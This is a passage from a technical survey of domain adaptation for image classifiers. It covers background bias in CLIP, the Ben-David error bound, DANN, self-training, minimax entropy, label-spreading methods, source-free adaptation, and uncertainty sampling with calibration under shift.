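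Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, dispute that backgrounds cause most of this drop. The benchmark's makers used CLIP's own accuracy to separate easy images from hard ones, so part of the drop comes from how the images were sorted. Agarwal and colleagues hid groups of patches one at a time to find which parts of an image drove CLIP's answer, and compared those parts with the outline of the animal. CLIP got 32.1% of the easy images and 46.6% of the hard ones wrong. The background caused 6.2% of the errors on easy images and 7.3% of those on hard ones. By that count, background errors affected about 2.0% of easy images and 3.4% of hard ones, which explains less than 1.5 points of the 14.5-point gap. Most errors came from confusing similar species, such as jaguars and cheetahs.

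Their controlled experiment points to a larger effect. They used an image-editing model to place objects from 33 ImageNet classes in 20 settings each, and CLIP's accuracy fell by 23.8 points on average. Some classes lost almost nothing, while others lost more than 50 points. Yet their method attributed only 15.6% of the errors on these images to the background, so either the method misses some of the background's influence or the editing model also altered the objects. The background's share rose to 33.9% when they made the objects smaller.

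Removing the background tests its effect on accuracy more directly. In *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) used a segmentation model to cut out each object before classifying it. This raised accuracy on all five of their benchmarks with misleading backgrounds, including CounterAnimal, but deciding which cut-out was the object of interest remained difficult.

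*From What to How* (2025) found that CLIP was more robust to misleading visual cues than linear classifiers trained on labelled images, but much worse when a class name had two meanings, such as "crane", or when the image contained written words.

### Sketches and renderings

Sketches have little texture and often no colour. The loss of colour is probably minor, since the ResNet-50 with basic training kept 92% of its accuracy on greyscale images. It kept 80% on images with less texture. If the two losses multiplied, it would keep about 73%. On sketches, an AlexNet trained on DomainNet's photographs reaches only about 41% of the accuracy of an AlexNet trained on sketches. The networks and classes differ, so the comparison is rough, but missing texture and colour don't seem to account for the whole loss.

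Sketches also change the local shapes that older CNNs depend on most. Pen strokes replace the edges between light and dark areas, and the artist may simplify the parts or alter their proportions. Still, some shape survives, and it is the most useful cue to keep. When Burgert and colleagues removed two cues at once, accuracy was highest with only shape left, lower with only texture and close to zero with only colour. Quickdraw's doodles distort the shape as well, which may be why a network trained on photographs classifies them much less accurately than careful sketches.

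With renderings as the source, the problem is reversed, because the target contains things the source lacks. Real photographs have clutter, sensor noise and light from many directions, while each of VisDA's 3D models appears under only four lights. Training on images without clutter doesn't teach a network to ignore it. Because there are about 80 views of each model, the network can also do very well by learning the surfaces and outlines of those particular models, which would be consistent with AlexNet's 99.9% accuracy on renderings. It may then make confident mistakes on real photographs. Lighting, clutter and noise all change at once in VisDA, so it can't be used to measure how much each contributes.

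### A bound on the target error

Learning theory describes the same problem without reference to particular cues. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on how large the target error can be for a classifier with two classes. Let H be the set of classifiers that training can choose from, such as all settings of a network's weights. For every classifier h in H,

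ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d_HΔH(S, T) + λ

The terms have these meanings:

- ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) are the errors of h on the source and the target, that is, the share of images it gets wrong.
- d_HΔH(S, T) is the HΔH-divergence, a measure of how differently the classifiers in H can behave on the two domains. Take two classifiers in H and find the share of source images and the share of target images on which they disagree. The divergence is twice the largest difference between those shares over all possible pairs.
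- λ is the error of the best single classifier for both domains. It is the smallest value of ε_S + ε_T that any one classifier in H achieves.

The proof compares h with the best joint classifier, h*. The target error of h is at most the target error of h* plus the rate at which the two disagree on the target. That rate exceeds their disagreement rate on the source by at most ½ d_HΔH. On the source, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate there is at most ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*). Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

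A toy example shows the sizes of the terms. Suppose a classifier labels an animal a dog if its snout is longer than some threshold, and a cat otherwise. In photographs, snout lengths are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the animals above 0.5 are dogs. Illustrators lengthen every snout by 0.2, so in drawings the lengths are spread evenly from 0.2 to 1.2, and the animals above 0.7 are dogs. Training on photographs gives a threshold of 0.48, slightly below the correct 0.5.

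The source error is 2%, because the classifier mislabels photographs with lengths between 0.48 and 0.5. Two thresholds classify an image differently when its length falls between them. Thresholds of 0 and 0.2 differ on 20% of photographs and on no drawings, and no pair has a larger gap between the domains, so half the divergence is 0.20. A threshold of 0.6 gets 10% wrong in each domain, and no threshold has a lower total error across the two, so λ is 0.20. The bound is therefore 0.02 + 0.20 + 0.20 = 0.42, or 42%. The actual error on drawings is 22%, from those with lengths between 0.48 and 0.7.

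We can estimate the source error from labelled source images, and the divergence without any class labels. Ben-David and colleagues show how to estimate a closely related divergence by training a classifier to tell source images from target images. If the classifier does no better than chance, the estimated divergence is zero.

But λ includes the error of h* on the target, which depends on the target's true labels. Suppose instead that the illustrators had drawn snouts accurately and preferred long-snouted animals. The lengths in the drawings would still be spread evenly from 0.2 to 1.2, but the dogs would be the animals with snouts longer than 0.5. Then λ would be zero, and the classifier trained on photographs would misclassify only 2% of drawings. Unlabelled drawings could not distinguish this case from the first, however many there were.

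### When aligning features raises the error

Many unsupervised methods try to shrink the divergence by training the backbone to produce features with the same distribution for source and target images, while keeping the source error low. In the toy example, this could mean subtracting 0.2 from every snout length in the drawings. If the illustrators exaggerated, the target error falls from 22% to 2%. If they preferred long-snouted animals, the subtraction moves the correct boundary for drawings from 0.5 to 0.3, and the target error rises from 2% to 18%. The source and target feature distributions match equally well in both cases.

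Giving the features the same distribution in both domains can be harmful when the class proportions differ, for example when dogs make up 50% of the photographs and 70% of the drawings. Any classifier using those features must then predict "dog" equally often in both domains, so its source and target errors add up to at least the difference in class proportions, here 20%. Reducing the source error therefore raises the lowest possible target error.

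Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, proved a lower limit on the sum of the source and target errors that applies even when the features are only partly aligned. When class proportions differ between the domains, the limit rises as the alignment improves. It applies to every method that learns such features.

Equal class proportions don't make alignment safe either. In a counterexample by Zhao and colleagues, source points lie between −1 and 0 and target points between 1 and 2. Half of each domain is positive: the right half of the source and the left half of the target. A classifier that answers "positive" between −½ and 1½ is therefore perfect on both. Shifting both sets onto the range from 0 to 1 aligns them exactly, but it puts the positive half of each domain on top of the negative half of the other. Every classifier's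 source and target errors now add up to 100%, so λ rises from 0 to 1. *Understanding the Limits of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation via Data Poisoning* (2021) notes that Zhao and colleagues' lower limit on error is uninformative when class proportions match, and derives another that still applies in that case.

These failures may also occur in practice. Zhao and colleagues cite reports that alignment fails between two sets of digit images, MNIST and SVHN. Beery and colleagues extended an alignment method to their many camera locations and saw no improvement over ordinary training. They didn't test why, but each location had its own mix of species, so differing class proportions are one possible reason.

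Target labels address both problems. They provide evidence about λ, and they can reveal the target's class proportions, which *Combating Label Distribution Shift for Active Domain Adaptation* (2022) uses to rebalance the source images before aligning features. Target labels also allow training to minimise α times the target error plus (1 − α) times the source error. Ben-David and colleagues show that this mixture differs from the true target error by at most (1 − α)(½ d_HΔH + λ). In the first version of the toy example, the difference is at most 0.20 when α is 0.5 and 0.04 when α is 0.9. However, the measured target error is noisy when there are few target labels, and a high α gives it more weight. The best α therefore depends on the number of labels and on how far apart the domains are.

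### How much the theory explains

For image networks, the bound is usually too loose to predict accuracy. The full theorem includes an extra term for sampling error. For a two-class linear classifier on 256 features, with 50,000 unlabelled images from each domain and 95% confidence, that term alone is about 1.4. Since no error can exceed 1, the bound gives no information. The term would be far larger for a whole network with millions of weights.

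The divergence is often large too. If a classifier in H can tell source from target images 90% of the time, half the divergence is typically at least 0.8. Photographs are easy to tell from sketches, yet networks trained on photographs classify far more sketches correctly than they would by guessing. The divergence can be large in such cases because it depends on the pair of classifiers in H whose rate of disagreement differs most between the domains, even if what they disagree about is irrelevant to the task. If every target image had a watermark, some pair would disagree only on images with watermarks, so the divergence would be large even though a classifier that ignored the watermark would lose no accuracy.

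The bound therefore can't explain a particular failure. Its three terms wouldn't show that a network missed a cow because the cow was on a beach. Identifying that cause takes an experiment that changes the background and keeps the cow, or one that crops the background away. The theory is more useful for showing that, without assumptions about how the domains are related, low source error and well-aligned features can't guarantee low target error, so some evidence about the target's labels is necessary.

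The theory offers less support for choosing the images carefully. Ben-David and colleagues' results for mixed training assume that the labelled target images are a random sample, which they are not when a sampling strategy chooses them. Guo and colleagues prove a bound, based on the cost of transporting one distribution onto another, that allows chosen images, but only under pure covariate shift and if the choice depends only on the features. The toy example suggests why choosing could still help. The two explanations for the drawings give different answers only for snout lengths between 0.5 and 0.7, which is one drawing in five. With random sampling, about four labels out of five would go to drawings that can't show which explanation is right.

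## Updating the model with no target labels or a few

Unlabelled target images are usually easy to collect, so a network can train on them before any are labelled. Most methods for this either make the source and target features similar or train the network on its own predictions. Labelling then only has to recover the accuracy that these methods do not.

### Domain-adversarial training

In 2015 and 2016, Yaroslav Ganin and colleagues developed the domain-adversarial neural network (DANN), which uses the kind of domain classifier that Ben-David and colleagues used to estimate divergence, but inside the training loop. Training adjusts the backbone until this classifier does little better than chance.

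Su and colleagues, who build their active method on DANN, add a third part to the usual backbone and classification head. This part, the discriminator, turns the features into d, the probability that the image comes from the source domain. The discriminator's score is

L_d = average of log d over source images + average of log(1 − d) over target images

If d is 0.9 for every source image and 0.1 for every target image, the score is −0.21. If the features contain no trace of the domain, the discriminator can't do better than d = 0.5 for every image, which gives −1.39. Each training step works like this:

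1. Run a batch of labelled source images and a batch of unlabelled target images through the backbone.
2. Compute the cross-entropy on the source images, and adjust the backbone and the head to lower it.
3. Compute L_d on both batches, and adjust the discriminator to raise it.
4. Adjust the backbone to lower L_d, which makes the two sets of features harder to tell apart.

Training is called adversarial because the discriminator learns to lower L_d while the backbone learns to raise it. In practice, a gradient reversal layer between them flips the sign of the gradient from the discriminator before it reaches the backbone, so one backward pass is enough to update both.

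A weight λ sets how much the fourth step counts relative to the second. Su and colleagues used 0.1 for handwritten digits and 0.0001 for Office-31. A good value evidently varies a lot between datasets, and without target labels nobody can measure target accuracy to choose it.

### Self-training

Self-training treats the network's own confident predictions, or pseudo-labels, as if they were true labels.

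1. Train the network on the source images.
2. Run it over the target images and keep those whose highest probability passes a threshold, such as 0.9.
3. Give each of these images its predicted class as a pseudo-label, and train on them together with the source images.
4. Return to step 2 with the updated network.

An image with a probability of 0.95 for its pseudo-label has a cross-entropy of only 0.05, so training on it has little direct effect. The gain probably comes from similar images below the threshold, whose features also change until those images pass the threshold too.

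Training on wrong pseudo-labels can also entrench the model's mistakes. The AlexNet trained on VisDA's renderings recognised only 2.9% of people, so it would give nearly all images of people the wrong pseudo-label. One partial remedy is to base the pseudo-labels on clusters of target images. Li and colleagues compute a centre for each class by averaging the features of all target images, weighted by their predicted probability for that class, and then give each image the class of its nearest centre. An image that the classifier got wrong can still receive the right label if its features are close to those of correctly classified images.

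Other methods work on the predictions without fixing any labels. The entropy of a prediction, H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes have the same. For probabilities of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04 it is 0.52, and the maximum for three classes is 1.10. Entropy minimisation adjusts the network to lower the entropy on target images. A network could achieve that by putting every image in one class, so information maximisation also rewards variety across the whole set:

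IM = H(average prediction) − average H(prediction)

If a network is certain about two images, IM is 0.69 when it puts them in different classes and 0 when it puts them in the same class.

### How much these methods gain under fair tuning

The published gains are large. In papers from 2021, the best method beat a source-only ResNet-50 by an average of 32.5 points on the Office-Home shift where the difference was greatest. Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2021), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, give two reasons to doubt these gains. Researchers rarely re-run the older methods they compare with, so those methods may never have been carefully tuned. They also use target labels to choose settings for their own methods, though an unsupervised method is not supposed to have those labels. Of the 35 surveyed papers with official code, the code for 30 used all the target labels this way. Six papers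 named a label-free procedure, but the code for five of them used the labels anyway.

Musgrave and colleagues then re-implemented methods from 20 papers. They tried 100 random settings for each method on each of 19 shifts and tested on target images the network had not trained on. They still used target labels to choose the best settings, so the results are optimistic for every method.

| Method | Office-31, average | Office-Home, average |
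|---|---|---|
| Source-only | 81.3% | 62.6% |
| DANN | 86.7% | 65.7% |
| Entropy minimisation | 85.8% | 66.7% |
| Information maximisation | 86.3% | 67.1% |
| Minimum class confusion | 87.9% | 69.8% |

Minimum class confusion, which penalises predictions that split their probability between classes, did best on Office-Home, beating source-only by 7.2 points on average. On the shift with the largest gap, the best method beat source-only by 12.7 points and DANN by 7.9, while the 2021 papers had reported gaps of 32.5 and 20.3. Seven of the 29 methods and variants scored below source-only on Office-Home. Some might have scored higher with other settings, since Musgrave and colleagues used one optimiser and one batch size for every method.

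Without target labels, one has to choose settings using a proxy for accuracy, such as the IM score of the whole target set. Musgrave and colleagues used this score to pick the method and its settings, after discarding models that had lost more than 2% of their source accuracy.

| Shift | Source-only | Chosen with target labels | Chosen by IM score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Art to Product | 69.1% | 73.8% | 68.2% |
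| Clipart to Real-World | 67.5% | 75.3% | 66.9% |
| Product to Art | 59.5% | 66.5% | 50.2% |
| Real-World to Clipart | 45.0% | 59.5% | 49.5% |

The IM score cost between 6 and 16 points, more than the average difference between DANN and the best method. On three of the four shifts the result was no better than source-only. (The source-only figures come from other target images in the same domains, so small differences mean little.)

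The drop in accuracy is smaller for someone who has already chosen a method. Minimum class confusion lost only 3.3 points on average when Musgrave and colleagues chose its settings by deep embedded validation, a proxy that weights each source image's loss by how much the image resembles the target domain. A drop of that size would preserve some of the method's gain. But they needed the target labels to identify this pairing of method and proxy as a good one.

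Later work mostly agrees that the problem is serious. *Better Practices for Domain Adaptation* (2023) describes a "mini 'replication crisis'". *Three New Validators and a Large-Scale Benchmark Ranking for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2022) ranks proxies on a million saved models from ten methods. *SKADA-Bench* (2024) includes label-free choice of settings in its test of older, shallow methods on text and medical data as well as images. In *A Study of Unsupervised Evaluation Metrics for Practical and Automatic Domain Adaptation* (2023), however, an automatic search without target labels found better settings than hand-tuning for four popular methods. *Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms* (2024) studies a related setting, where the model adapts while in use, and finds that 100 random target labels were usually enough to pick settings within 1% of the best.

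### Better backbones and more unlabelled images

Kalluri, Ravichandran and Chandraker (2024) began *UDA-Bench*, a large comparison, by taking the published code of several methods, switching off the adaptation and training on the source alone. Target accuracy should have been the same for every method, but it varied significantly because the programs differed in their classification heads, image augmentation and test procedures. *UDA-Bench* therefore rebuilt the methods in one framework, with each method's default settings. Many of those defaults were probably tuned on target labels, so the methods' gains are likely to be overestimated.

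The gains from adaptation shrank when the backbone improved. On DomainNet's shift from photographs to clip art, the best method raised accuracy over source-only training by about 9 points (20% in relative terms) with a ResNet-50, and by about 4 points (7%) with Swin, a vision transformer of similar size. Swin reached 55.5% without adaptation, slightly more than the 54.5% of the best method using a ResNet-50.

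Pretraining on relevant images helped in a similar way. For a shift from bird photographs to bird drawings, Kalluri and colleagues replaced ImageNet pretraining with the same number of nature photographs from iNaturalist, and source-only accuracy rose from 50.2% to 58.8%.

Adaptation can also reduce accuracy. In GeoPlaces, a network is trained to classify places in the United States and tested on places in Asia. A ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet reached 34.6% accuracy without adaptation, and all four adaptation methods in one comparison lowered it to between 26.9% and 33.0%.

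More unlabelled images made little difference. On the shift from photographs to clip art, every method trained with a quarter of the target images came within a point of its accuracy with all of them. Kalluri and colleagues see a conflict with the theory of Ben-David and colleagues, which predicts that more target images should lower the error. The conflict looks smaller than they suggest, because extra unlabelled images only reduce the sampling error in the theory's error bound and leave λ, the error of the best classifier for both domains, unchanged.

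### Fine-tuning on a few target labels

Sun and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on Office-Home with labels for a random 5% of the target images and reached 69.6% accuracy. Musgrave and colleagues got about the same accuracy, 69.8%, from the best method with no target labels, although their test was stricter. Plain fine-tuning ignores the unlabelled images, which are clearly worth using alongside the labels.

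The simplest form of fine-tuning uses only the labelled target images. With two to five labels per class, the network soon fits those images and learns little more from them, so many methods keep training on the source images too.

One way to train on labelled images from both domains is to draw a separate batch from each at every step and add the two average cross-entropies. The target images count for half of the loss, however few there are. Another way is to pool all labelled images and draw mixed batches. With Art as the source and 5% of Clipart as the target labels, the pool has 2,427 source images and 218 target images. A batch of 32 would contain on average two or three target images after all five labelling rounds, and fewer than one after the first.

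A mixed pool needs only one batch per step, which saves memory and computation. Su and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for it. If the network makes no errors on the labelled images, their version of the error bound is tightest when each domain's weight equals its share of those images. But they assume that one network can fit both domains perfectly, so they leave out the conflict between domains that would justify giving the target more weight.

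Sun and colleagues compared training on a mixed pool of source and target images with training on separate batches from each domain. With randomly chosen target images, the two methods performed almost equally on Office-Home, at 69.4% for the mixed pool and 69.6% for separate batches. The researchers expect the mixed pool to fall further behind when the domains are further apart, because the source images dominate the training.

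### Minimax entropy

Minimax entropy (MME), which Kuniaki Saito and colleagues proposed in 2019 for semi-supervised adaptation, uses the unlabelled images as well. Like DANN, it adjusts two parts of the network in opposite directions, but it relies on the classification head instead of a discriminator. The head holds one list of weights per class. An image scores highly for a class when its features point in the same direction as that class's weights, so the weights act as a prototype. Because source labels far outnumber target labels, the prototypes end up closer to the source images than to target images of the same class.

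Each training step lowers the cross-entropy on labelled images from both domains. It also makes two opposed adjustments using the unlabelled target images:

- It adjusts the head to *raise* the entropy of the predictions. Entropy is highest when the target images are about equally similar to every prototype, so this moves the prototypes away from the source images and towards the target images.
- It adjusts the backbone to *lower* the entropy. This moves the features of each target image towards one of the prototypes, so that the images form a cluster for each class.

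Plain entropy minimisation trains both the feature extractor and the classifier to lower the entropy of the predictions. The prototypes then stay near the source images, and the features of a target image can move towards the wrong prototype.

Prabhu and colleagues compared fine-tuning, DANN and MME, using their own rule to pick the images each time. The digit results are for the shift from SVHN (photographs of house numbers) to MNIST (handwritten digits). The DomainNet columns average four shifts.

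| Training method | Digits, 30 labels | Digits, 60 | Digits, 150 | DomainNet, 1,000 | DomainNet, 2,000 | DomainNet, 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 83.9% | 89.4% | 94.5% | 40.7% | 44.3% | 48.6% |
| DANN | 90.9% | 93.1% | 95.3% | 41.9% | 45.4% | 49.6% |
| MME | 91.1% | 93.9% | 96.2% | 43.1% | 46.8% | 51.3% |

MME was best in every column. On DomainNet, its lead over fine-tuning stayed between 2.4 and 2.7 points, even with 5,000 labels. Prabhu and colleagues also tested plain entropy minimisation and two other alignment methods on the shift from clip art to sketches, and MME beat them all.

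Replacing fine-tuning with MME can improve accuracy even when the images to label are chosen at random. With random selection on Office-Home, Sun and colleagues raised accuracy from 69.6% to 74.6% this way, without labelling more images.

### When adversarial training stops helping

DANN beat fine-tuning on the digits by 7.0 points with 30 labels, 3.7 with 60 and 0.8 with 150. Su and colleagues had earlier tested the same shift with up to 300 labels, using their own selection rule, and found that fine-tuning overtook adversarial training at about 250 labels, or 25 per digit.

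Su and colleagues' explanation is that the source images become less useful as target labels accumulate. Adversarial training makes the target features resemble the source features, which helps while the source labels are the main evidence about the classes. With 25 examples of each digit, the network can learn the classes from the target itself, but adversarial training still pushes the features to match the source. If the match is imperfect, for instance because the class proportions differ, it causes some error that extra labels cannot remove. Su and colleagues didn't test this explanation separately, though the shrinking lead in Prabhu and colleagues' results is consistent with it.

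The threshold also depends on which images have labels. When the labeled images were chosen at random, fine-tuning was already the best of the four training methods Su and colleagues tried. They attribute this to uneven batches. Ten random images can easily include several of one digit and none of another, and adversarial training then does well on the digits with many labels and badly on the rest.

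On a version of VisDA, adversarial training improved accuracy when there were no target labels but did not improve it further once there were a few. Su and colleagues suggest that this is because the gap between renderings and photographs is large, so labelled photographs help more than better alignment, and because the ImageNet backbone had already been trained on photographs.

In another of their experiments, on finding cars in street scenes, the source images and the alignment both become less useful as labels are added. All the labelled images are chosen at random, and the scores are mean average precision, a measure of detection accuracy.

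| Training method | 10 labelled images | 50 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target images only | 29.0 | 48.3 | 58.8 |
| Source first, then fine-tuning on target | 41.0 | 51.4 | 59.8 |
| Source and target in one pool | 45.5 | 54.9 | 61.6 |
| One pool, with adversarial training | 47.4 | 55.2 | 61.7 |

Adversarial training improves on the mixed pool by 1.9 points with 10 labelled images and by almost nothing with 200. Leaving out the source entirely lowers the result by 18.4 points with 10 images but by only 2.9 with 200.

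### Spreading labels to neighbouring images

Su and colleagues' results concern alignment. Self-training makes a different use of unlabelled images, and a few true labels make it safer because the network can start from images whose classes are certain. LADA, the method of Sun and colleagues, picks images in regions where the network's predictions are inconsistent and then lets the training set grow outwards from them. It needs to grow because each round of a 5% budget adds only 1% of the target images, which the network learns in a fraction of an epoch. The procedure in each epoch is as follows:

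1. Start an "anchor set" that contains only the target images with human labels.
2. Train on a batch from the anchor set alongside a batch of source images.
3. For each anchor image in the batch, pick one of its ten nearest neighbours in feature space at random. If the network gives some class a probability of at least 0.9, make the neighbour a candidate, with that class as its pseudo-label.
4. Reject candidates from classes that are already common in the anchor set more often than those from rare classes.
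5. After each pass through the anchor set, add the accepted candidates and continue.

The neighbour gets the network's own prediction, not a copy of the human label. This assumes that a confident prediction is more trustworthy near an image whose label is certain. The anchor set resets to the human labels at the start of every epoch, so wrong pseudo-labels do not build up.

To calculate the probability of rejecting a candidate, the method subtracts the rarest class's share of the anchor set from the share of the candidate's class, then divides the result by the most common class's share. If the most common class makes up 5% of the set and the rarest 1%, a candidate from a class with 3% has a 40% chance of rejection. The method also uses strong augmentation, blending each anchor image with a randomly distorted copy of itself.

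Sun and colleagues added these parts one at a time on Office-Home, with 5% of the target images labelled and the same rule for picking them throughout.

| Training method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the chosen images | 75.3% |
| Adding confident neighbours | 77.9% |
| Neighbours and class balancing | 79.5% |
| Neighbours and strong augmentation | 79.6% |
| Neighbours, class balancing and strong augmentation | 80.0% |

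Better use of the same number of labels added 4.7 points. Class balancing and augmentation each added about 1.6 points alone but only 2.1 together, so their benefits overlap. MME, with the same rule for picking images, reached 78.2%.

Whether the images need to be neighbours is less clear. Sun and colleagues also tested taking confident images from anywhere in the target domain. This scored slightly higher than using neighbours on Office-Home (80.5% against 80.0%) but lower on VisDA (90.2% against 91.2%). Most of the gain on Office-Home therefore comes from balanced self-training in general. Neighbours helped more when the team made the shift harder by mislabelling some source images. Confident predictions far from any human label then became less reliable, and accuracy without neighbours fell much faster. A network adapting to a very different domain may face the same problem.

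### Adapting without the source images

All the methods so far train on the source images, which are not always available. A hospital may be allowed to share a trained model but not its patients' scans. In source-free adaptation, the person adapting the model has only its weights and the target images. Self-training can still run in this setting, but DANN can't, because its discriminator needs source images to compare with the target images.

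Wang, Han and colleagues (2023), in *MHPL*, use the source model to choose all the images for human labeling at once, 5% of the target set. Choosing early suits their rule, which looks for images unlike the source, because adaptation would blur that difference. They then train on the human labels and on pseudo-labels from clustering. They give the pseudo-labels a weight of only 0.3 because many are wrong, but dropping them made the results worse.

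In their Office-Home tests with VGG, an older convolutional network, the source model alone got 54.3%. Self-training without any target labels gave the largest gain, raising this to 63.3%. Labelling a random 5% of the images raised it to 67.5%. The full method, which makes a better choice of images to label and uses a loss function that gives the labelled ones more weight, reached 72.5%.

The accuracy lost by not having the source images is harder to estimate. The next table gives published average accuracies on Office-Home with 5% of the target images labelled and a ResNet-50 backbone. Li and colleagues collected these results, and UniMoS++ is their own method. DAPM-TT corrects the model's confidence before picking images to label.

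| Method | With source images | Without source images |
|---|---|---|
| UniMoS++ | 82.4% | 81.1% |
| DAPM-TT | 77.1% | 77.3% |
| MHPL | 77.2% | 79.3% |

The table's two MHPL figures come from different protocols. Wang and colleagues got the source-free figure with their whole training procedure. Sun and colleagues got the other, which uses source images, by keeping MHPL's rule for picking images but training with MME over five rounds. MHPL's worse result with source images is therefore better evidence about the training procedure than about the source images.

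The comparison for UniMoS++ is cleaner because the same team ran both versions, and the drop in accuracy was 1.3 points. But UniMoS++ uses CLIP, which classifies 71.8% of Office-Home correctly before adaptation, so it relies less on the source data than a network pretrained on ImageNet.

Comparisons within the source-free literature have a similar flaw. Wang and colleagues could not run the usual active methods without source images, so they copied those methods' best scores from papers that had used source images. A source-free method that beats those scores may do so because of a better training procedure. Choosing settings without target labels also remains a problem, and *Better Practices for Domain Adaptation* lists source-free adaptation among the affected cases.

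## Choosing the images the model is least sure of

The simplest sampling strategies use only the network's softmax probabilities to score every unlabelled target image for uncertainty, then send the most uncertain images to the annotators. Three scores are common. In the formulas, p₁ is the highest class probability and p₂ is the second highest.

- Least confidence is 1 − p₁.
- Margin is p₁ − p₂. A small margin means high uncertainty, so the rule picks the images with the smallest margins.
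- Entropy is −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, the same quantity that entropy minimisation lowers during training.

The three scores can favour different images, as in this invented example with five classes.

| Image | Mug | Bottle | Vase | Lamp | Clock | Least confidence | Margin | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.52 | **0.02** | 0.94 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.25 | **1.50** |
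| C | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.01 | 0.01 | **0.64** | 0.05 | 1.19 |

If only one image can be labelled, margin selects A, entropy selects B and least confidence selects C. Labelling A would settle a choice between mug and bottle. For B, the network gives one class a clearly higher probability than any other, and the entropy is high only because the network splits the remaining probability among four other classes.

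All three rules assume that a label has little effect on training when the network already predicts it, just as a confident pseudo-label has little direct effect. With cross-entropy, the push on each class score equals the difference between the label (1 for the correct class, 0 for the rest) and the predicted probability. For image A, the push on the correct class's score is at least 0.52, whichever class that is. An image's entropy is the average cross-entropy it would have if its true label were drawn at random from the network's probabilities.

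The argument holds only if those probabilities are roughly right. If the network gives 0.95 to a wrong class, the correct class gets at most 0.05, and the push on its score is at least 0.95. Labels for confident mistakes would therefore change the network most, but uncertainty sampling ranks those images last.

### Confidence under domain shift

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence, meaning the highest probability it gives any class, matches its accuracy. For example, a calibrated classifier is right on 80% of the images where its confidence is 0.8. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Images are grouped into bins by confidence, and the ECE is the average gap between a bin's mean confidence and its accuracy, weighted by the number of images in each bin.

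Suppose a network classifies 60 images with confidence 0.95 and gets 45 right, and classifies 40 with confidence 0.55 and gets 20 right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.20 and 0.05, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.14. With 40 labels, uncertainty sampling would label the whole second group, finding its 20 mistakes but none of the 15 in the first.

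*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019) is the standard early study of calibration under shift. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues trained ResNets on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and tested them on 80 distorted versions of the test images, made with 16 kinds of distortion at five strengths. They also tried temperature scaling and ensembles as remedies. Temperature scaling divides all the class scores by a constant, chosen on undistorted images, before the softmax. The ensemble averages the predictions of ten separately trained networks. The table gives the median and upper-quartile ECE across the distorted versions.

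| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Temperature scaling worked well for mild distortions but much less well for strong ones. Ensembles worked better on strong distortions, and an ensemble of five networks gave most of the benefit.

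In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) compared three older networks, including a ResNet, with three newer ones and found that the newer ones were underconfident on ordinary ImageNet photographs. Shift partly cancelled this underconfidence, because it tends to raise confidence relative to accuracy. On ImageNet-V2, a newly collected test set, the ECE of the newer networks fell by 0.022 to 0.037, while that of the older ones rose by 0.016 to 0.051. Recalibrating the newer networks could then make their calibration worse. Under the strongest distortions, the ECE of EVA, one of the newer networks, was 0.034 higher after temperature scaling than with no correction.

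*Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) reports results for 420 models trained on eight tasks with natural shifts, including Camelyon17, iWildCam and DomainNet with photographs as the source. Classifiers fine-tuned from large pretrained networks such as CLIP and DINOv2 were consistently better calibrated than classifiers trained from scratch, and ensembles of the fine-tuned classifiers were the best calibrated. Most active domain adaptation papers use a ResNet-50 with ImageNet weights, which belongs to neither group, but Hekler and colleagues' results for older networks suggest that it will be overconfident.

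After unsupervised adaptation, a network is usually still more accurate on the source than on the target, so calibrating it on source images hides its overconfidence on the target (*Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems*, 2026). *Calibration of Network Confidence for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Using Estimated Accuracy* (2024) reports that earlier methods for this setting do not work at all, and proposes estimating accuracy on the target images themselves. Labels from uncertainty sampling are little help here, because they come from low-confidence images and overconfidence shows up in the rest.

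However, ECE is only an indirect guide to how well a sampling strategy will work. Sampling depends on how the images rank by confidence, and a network that is overconfident by a similar amount on every image would still rank them sensibly. Sampling suffers when mistakes rank among the most confident predictions, and an average gap does not measure how many of those there are.

### Near-copies and outliers

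Uncertainty sampling scores each image separately. Similar images get nearly the same score, so if one blurred "7" has the highest entropy in the pool, other blurred 7s will probably be chosen next. Labeling the first would already have given the model most of the information available from the others.

Prabhu and colleagues showed this on the digit shift from SVHN to MNIST. They projected the trained network's outputs for the target images onto a plane and marked the images that each rule picked. The network was uncertain about the images with the highest entropy, but those images were redundant. Their method, CLUE, avoids the redundancy by clustering the images first. After fine-tuning on 30 labels, the network reached 65.8% accuracy with entropy sampling and 82.0% with margin sampling. With 150 labels, the gap shrank to 2.6 points.

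Outliers also waste labels. In *Transferable Query Selection for Active Domain Adaptation*, Fu, Cao and colleagues give the examples of an all-black image and a photograph whose object is hard to make out. A network may remain uncertain about such images however long it trains, and labelling them teaches it nothing about the rest of the domain.

### AADA: entropy times the odds of being a target image

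AADA, the method of Su and colleagues, uses the discriminator from domain-adversarial training to favour images that look unlike the source. If d is the discriminator's probability that image x comes from the source domain, the score is

s(x) = (1 − d)/d × H(x)

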